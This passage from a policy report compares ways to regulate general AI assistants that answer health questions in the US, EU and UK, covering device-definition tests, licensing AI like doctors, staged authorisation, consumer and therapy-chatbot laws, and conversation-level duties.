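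Model legislation in the US shows how a lawmaker might write such a test. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts bills for state legislators to adopt, has published a model *Clinical AI Services Act*. It would exempt from regulation software that only stores, displays or retrieves information without analysing or interpreting it for a particular patient. It would also exempt advice to a licensed professional who keeps responsibility for the decision.

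By that wording, "Doctors usually diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c of 6.5% or above" is retrieval, and "Your 6.8% suggests diabetes" is interpretation. One follow-up question can take an assistant from the first to the second. Because the exemption covers systems that "solely" handle information in these ways, a general assistant that can do both could lose the exemption for all its uses.

Companies could easily get round an output test by using vague wording. The Airlock delegates thought "You may have this disease" did not indicate that a product was a device, so a company could train its model to say "may" and change nothing else. If the regulator counted cautious replies too, companies' best remaining option would be to stop discussing personal results.

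The law would also have to change in all three places. In the US, "intended" is in the statute, so only Congress can remove it. The EU would have to amend its definition of intended purpose, and the UK its 2002 Regulations. These changes would affect every other product whose regulatory status depends on its maker's stated purpose, from spreadsheets to laboratory reagents.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

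Doctors, like general-purpose AI assistants, have no single intended use, and regulators aren't expected to test a doctor's reply to every possible question. Several groups of American researchers therefore propose treating clinical AI like a member of the profession. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out the most detailed plan in *JAMA* in April 2026. It covers AI that makes care decisions "without per-case clinician review", as quoted in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026).

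The argument starts from the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that tools which make existing doctors faster can add only so much capacity, because a doctor still has to be there to use them. Adding more requires software that handles some care by itself. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most of its physicians.

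Under the licensing approach, an AI would first sit all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialist exams, and would have to match or beat the median recent human candidate. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, as newly qualified doctors do during residency, with human clinicians reviewing its cases. After that it would get a licence for a defined job in that clinic. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, and the AI would pass anything outside its scope to a person.

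Bressman and colleagues had proposed a similar system in November 2025, but with the work divided among more bodies. According to Penn LDI, they would ideally like a new federal licensing board, but existing bodies could do much of its work. The FDA could keep assessing models before release, selected hospitals could run the supervised period, and state medical boards could handle complaints. Regulators could put a model on probation, require a fix or revoke its licence, and a public database would list disciplined models. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reported a third version from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who called current device frameworks "ill equipped" for generative AI. Google sells such tools, so it has an interest in which framework replaces the current ones.

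The supervised period is the strongest part of these plans because it exposes the model to real patients while someone can still correct it. The exam is the weakest part. Leading models have done very well on licensing-exam questions for some time, so few would fail. When ChatGPT Health underestimated a severe asthma attack in an independent test, it identified the rising carbon dioxide but gave reasons to discount it. Multiple-choice questions are poor at finding such errors of judgement.

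The supervised period would also provide only limited evidence of safety. If clinicians reviewed 3,000 cases and found no serious error, they could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000. That might be enough for a rural clinic, but with 300 million people using the assistant each week, it could still mean up to 300,000 serious errors a week.

The proposals disagree about what a licence should cover. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes a version in which the developer gets a licence for the base model. Bergman would license one AI system in one setting, and criticised the White House's 2026 executive order on frontier models for reviewing models when "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". Bergman has the better case, since a model's behaviour depends heavily on its instructions and the software around it.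 But licensing every deployment means a supervised period for each clinic, which small clinics could not afford.

In an editorial published with the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg (2025) welcomed the idea but argued that someone would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before release, so some central regulation would remain. The editorial also said that the proposal does not settle who would be responsible for the AI's mistakes, and that medical boards might lack the expertise to judge software.

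Licensing has a more basic problem for A and B, because these licences are for AI that makes care decisions in a clinic, and the makers of general assistants deny that their products make any. When someone at home asks about a blood test, no clinic supervises the exchange. If the licence were voluntary, the company behind A would have no reason to enter it for the exam. If the law instead banned unlicensed AI from diagnosing, a court would have to decide whether "Your 6.8% suggests diabetes" is a diagnosis, a question that device law has not settled either.

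### Who could issue the licence

In the US, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so software that does a doctor's job could fall under state licensing, FDA regulation or both. Law360 reported that lawyers worry about confusion between regulators and about the limits of the FDA's authority.

Some state-level proposals claim full authority over medical AI for the states. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that writes model state bills, begins its *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) with a finding that states are sovereign over the practice of medicine. The bill defines a clinical AI service as distinct from a commercial device. That label can't bind the FDA, because federal rules apply to any software that meets the federal definition of a device, whatever a state calls it.

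The August version of the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) creates three classes of licence and four levels of autonomy, and guarantees applicants a decision within 90 days of a complete application. Its board would need a two-thirds vote to restrict what AI may do or to limit entry to the market, so on a board of nine, four members could block a new restriction even after a run of injuries. The Institute says that regulation must not protect the incomes of human clinicians, which is a fair concern, but this rule would also protect AI companies from restrictions that an ordinarily cautious regulator would impose.

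A Utah law allows AI to prescribe some drugs, though Penn LDI described the legal position as unsettled at best. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would amend federal law to let AI do so with a state's approval, which suggests that current law may not permit this. The bill had not left committee. The FDA had not objected to Utah's experiment.

Bergman proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the health department, fund it with developers' fees, and make its certificates binding on the states. An executive order could not bind the states, since only Congress can override state law. States would keep control over supervision, insurance coverage and the scope of what AI may do. This would settle the dispute, but Congress would have to take power from 50 licensing systems at once, and states were already considering more than 250 AI bills in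 health care.

Licensing AI assistants as doctors are licensed would raise different problems in Europe. Each EU country licenses its own doctors, but under the Medical Device Regulation a country can't restrict the sale of a device that complies with the regulation. Germany, for example, would therefore find it hard to require a licence for an assistant that already had a device certificate. In the UK, broadly speaking, anyone may give medical advice as long as they don't pose as a registered doctor, so Parliament would have to restrict the activity to licence holders before a licence had much effect.

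### Learner plates

The UK's National Commission preferred to reform the device route. It recommended that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages. A new model would start under close supervision with tight limits, and would get fuller authorisation once it had performed safely in real use. The Commission hopes this will give British patients access to promising models before patients elsewhere.

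This is the best of the proposals for B. The company could offer a few thousand people a version of its health mode that explains only common blood tests, while clinicians read the conversations. This would give the regulator an option between refusing an unproven product and allowing it everywhere.

The arithmetic also looks favorable at first. By the rule of three, if reviewers find no dangerous replies at one stage, a stage ten times larger should produce no more than about 30, whatever the size of the first. Five tenfold increases would take a stage of 3,000 conversations to one of 300 million.

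At two minutes each, reviewers would need 10,000 hours to read 300,000 conversations, so from the third stage the regulator would have to rely on samples and automatic detectors, which miss things. If each stage lasted 12 weeks, the product would need more than a year to reach full release, and the company would probably want to replace the model before then. Unless a new version could keep its predecessor's progress through the stages, most assistants would never reach full release. This proposal therefore depends on the Commission's separate one for authorising planned changes in advance.

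An EU notified body can already restrict a certificate to certain groups of patients or require further studies after release. The FDA's TEMPO pilot does something similar for a few supervised products.

Staging does little for A, because it already has hundreds of millions of users and its maker has no reason to apply. The public may also have been picturing a different kind of product when it supported the Commission's approach. The 78 people who took part in workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York made accuracy their top priority and human oversight a critical condition. No one oversees an assistant that someone uses on their phone at night, even if it has passed every stage.

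### Consumer law and the therapy-chatbot laws

A government could also classify general assistants as information tools, like medical encyclopaedias and search engines, and leave them to ordinary law. People could then keep asking about blood tests when no surgery is open, companies would not have to make replies vaguer for legal reasons, and regulators could concentrate on products that treat patients.

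Consumer law applies whether or not a product is a medical device. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including health claims without good evidence. EU law bans false claims that a product can cure illness, and since 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. If the company behind B advertised that its explanations were as reliable as a doctor's, regulators in any of the three jurisdictions could ask for proof.

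These powers are weak where the company has made no claims. Suppose the general chat in A gives someone a dose for a relative's leftover diabetes tablets. The company has not deceived anyone, since the screen displays "not medical advice". An American regulator could argue that the product was unfair because it caused serious harm that users could not reasonably avoid, but this would be difficult to test in a case where the user had ignored a plain warning.

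Several US states have written narrower laws for mental health. Illinois, Utah and Nevada restrict therapy chatbots, according to Dworkin (2025), a lawyer at Covington. All three laws date from 2025, but their terms differ considerably.

Illinois bans anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental-health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires suppliers to disclose that the user is talking to AI, and restricts the sale of health information that users reveal.

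Utah's trigger is the most interesting of the three for a general assistant. The law applies if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can, so a company can't avoid the law just by making no claims about therapy. Even so, the general chat in A probably falls outside all three laws, because its maker doesn't offer therapy and few people would take a tool for recipes and spreadsheets to be a therapist. None of the laws would apply to the HbA1c result either.

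Fifty different state laws would be expensive to follow and easy to confuse. *Paranoid Android*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's review of 116 comments on the FDA's mental-health docket of late 2025, found that clinicians' groups wanted the agency to lead so that patients' protection would not vary by state. Bressman similarly told Penn LDI that state differences will grow as long as the FDA and Congress say nothing.

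The larger objection to relying on lawsuits and fines is that they come only after someone has been harmed. Liability gives a large company a reason to be careful, but it provides no evidence of whether the assistant recognises diabetic ketoacidosis.

### Duties that follow the conversation

The remaining design attaches duties to health conversations themselves. A 2025 California law on companion chatbots already works roughly this way. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, and requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Coverage depends on what the chatbot can do, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

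A health version could apply to any assistant with, say, more than a million weekly users. The operator would have to test the assistant regularly on medical emergencies, using cases that an outside body keeps secret, and publish the results. The operator would also have to report serious injuries it learns of, and make the assistant take account of a user's stated plan to treat a dangerous condition alone. Regulators would not have to decide whether the product is a device, and the operator could not avoid these duties by changing its advertising.

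Testing would be cheap for a company of this size, since covering 20 kinds of emergency would take about 6,000 conversations. Monitoring live conversations would cost far more. The detector in the monitoring example produced 1,089 alerts from 100,000 conversations, which meant about 36 hours of checking. At that rate, if 300 million people a week each had one health conversation, checking every alert would take about 109,000 hours a week, or more than 2,700 full-time staff. A sensible law would therefore require an automatic response to danger and human review of a sample.

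The company could evade these duties by refusing health questions, so the law would also have to treat excessive refusal as a failure. People could switch to a smaller assistant below the threshold, or run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, with no operator to hold responsible. Privacy is a harder problem, because the company would have to scan private conversations to notice danger. A right to turn off the monitoring would help, but some of the people most at risk would turn it off.

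In the US, a state could probably impose the testing and reporting duties now, but rules about the content of replies would invite a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The EU has a partial precedent in its Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly EU users to assess the risks they create, including risks to public health. Whether a chat assistant counts as a search engine is debatable. The UK would need new legislation, because the MHRA's device powers don't cover products that aren't devices.

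For A, this design fits the danger better than the others because the danger depends on how many people rely on the assistant and what they ask. The design would not show that the assistant is safe or useful, and a company that wanted to claim either would still need device authorisation.

### What commenters asked the FDA for

Patients, healthcare providers and device firms were among those who commented on the FDA's August discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Because the discussion paper covered only devices, the comments are mostly relevant to products like C, but they indicate how much support the wider reforms might get.

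Provider groups wanted makers held responsible for their tools. In late 2025 the American Hospital Association had already noted that more than 96% of AI-enabled devices had come through the 510(k) process, and argued that this process limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at once. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reported that the association suggested quicker clearance for manufacturers that submit a detailed plan for monitoring after release. That is close to the UK's staged approach, and a general assistant would need something similar because its uses are unlimited.

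The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted less change. It asked the FDA to avoid thresholds at which a small difference brings much heavier requirements, and to develop testing standards with industry. It also warned that a framework that is too strict or too loose could let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The Chamber would presumably oppose an output test, which would bring most of its members' assistants under FDA regulation.

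Device firms have long held that the FDA needs no new powers. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the device industry's trade group, considered the agency's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. Makers of conventional devices have little reason to want lighter rules for a chatbot that might compete with them, so their position could change if Congress proposed a separate licence for AI.

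Doctors and patients have generally asked for more oversight. The AMA, the main American doctors' association, called for oversight in proportion to risk. In the 2025 comments on monitoring, patients wanted stronger reporting of problems after release. Clinicians who wrote about mental-health chatbots objected that software can't meet a therapist's duties, such as reporting suspected abuse. Some developers in the same docket supported plain-language disclosures and a clear line between wellness tools and products that make clinical claims.

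A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the August paper would inform future guidance. The FDA can use guidance to explain how it reads the definition of a device and to announce what it will not enforce, but it can't use guidance to extend the definition to products outside it. Anyone who wants rules for the general chat in A will have to persuade Congress or a state legislature.
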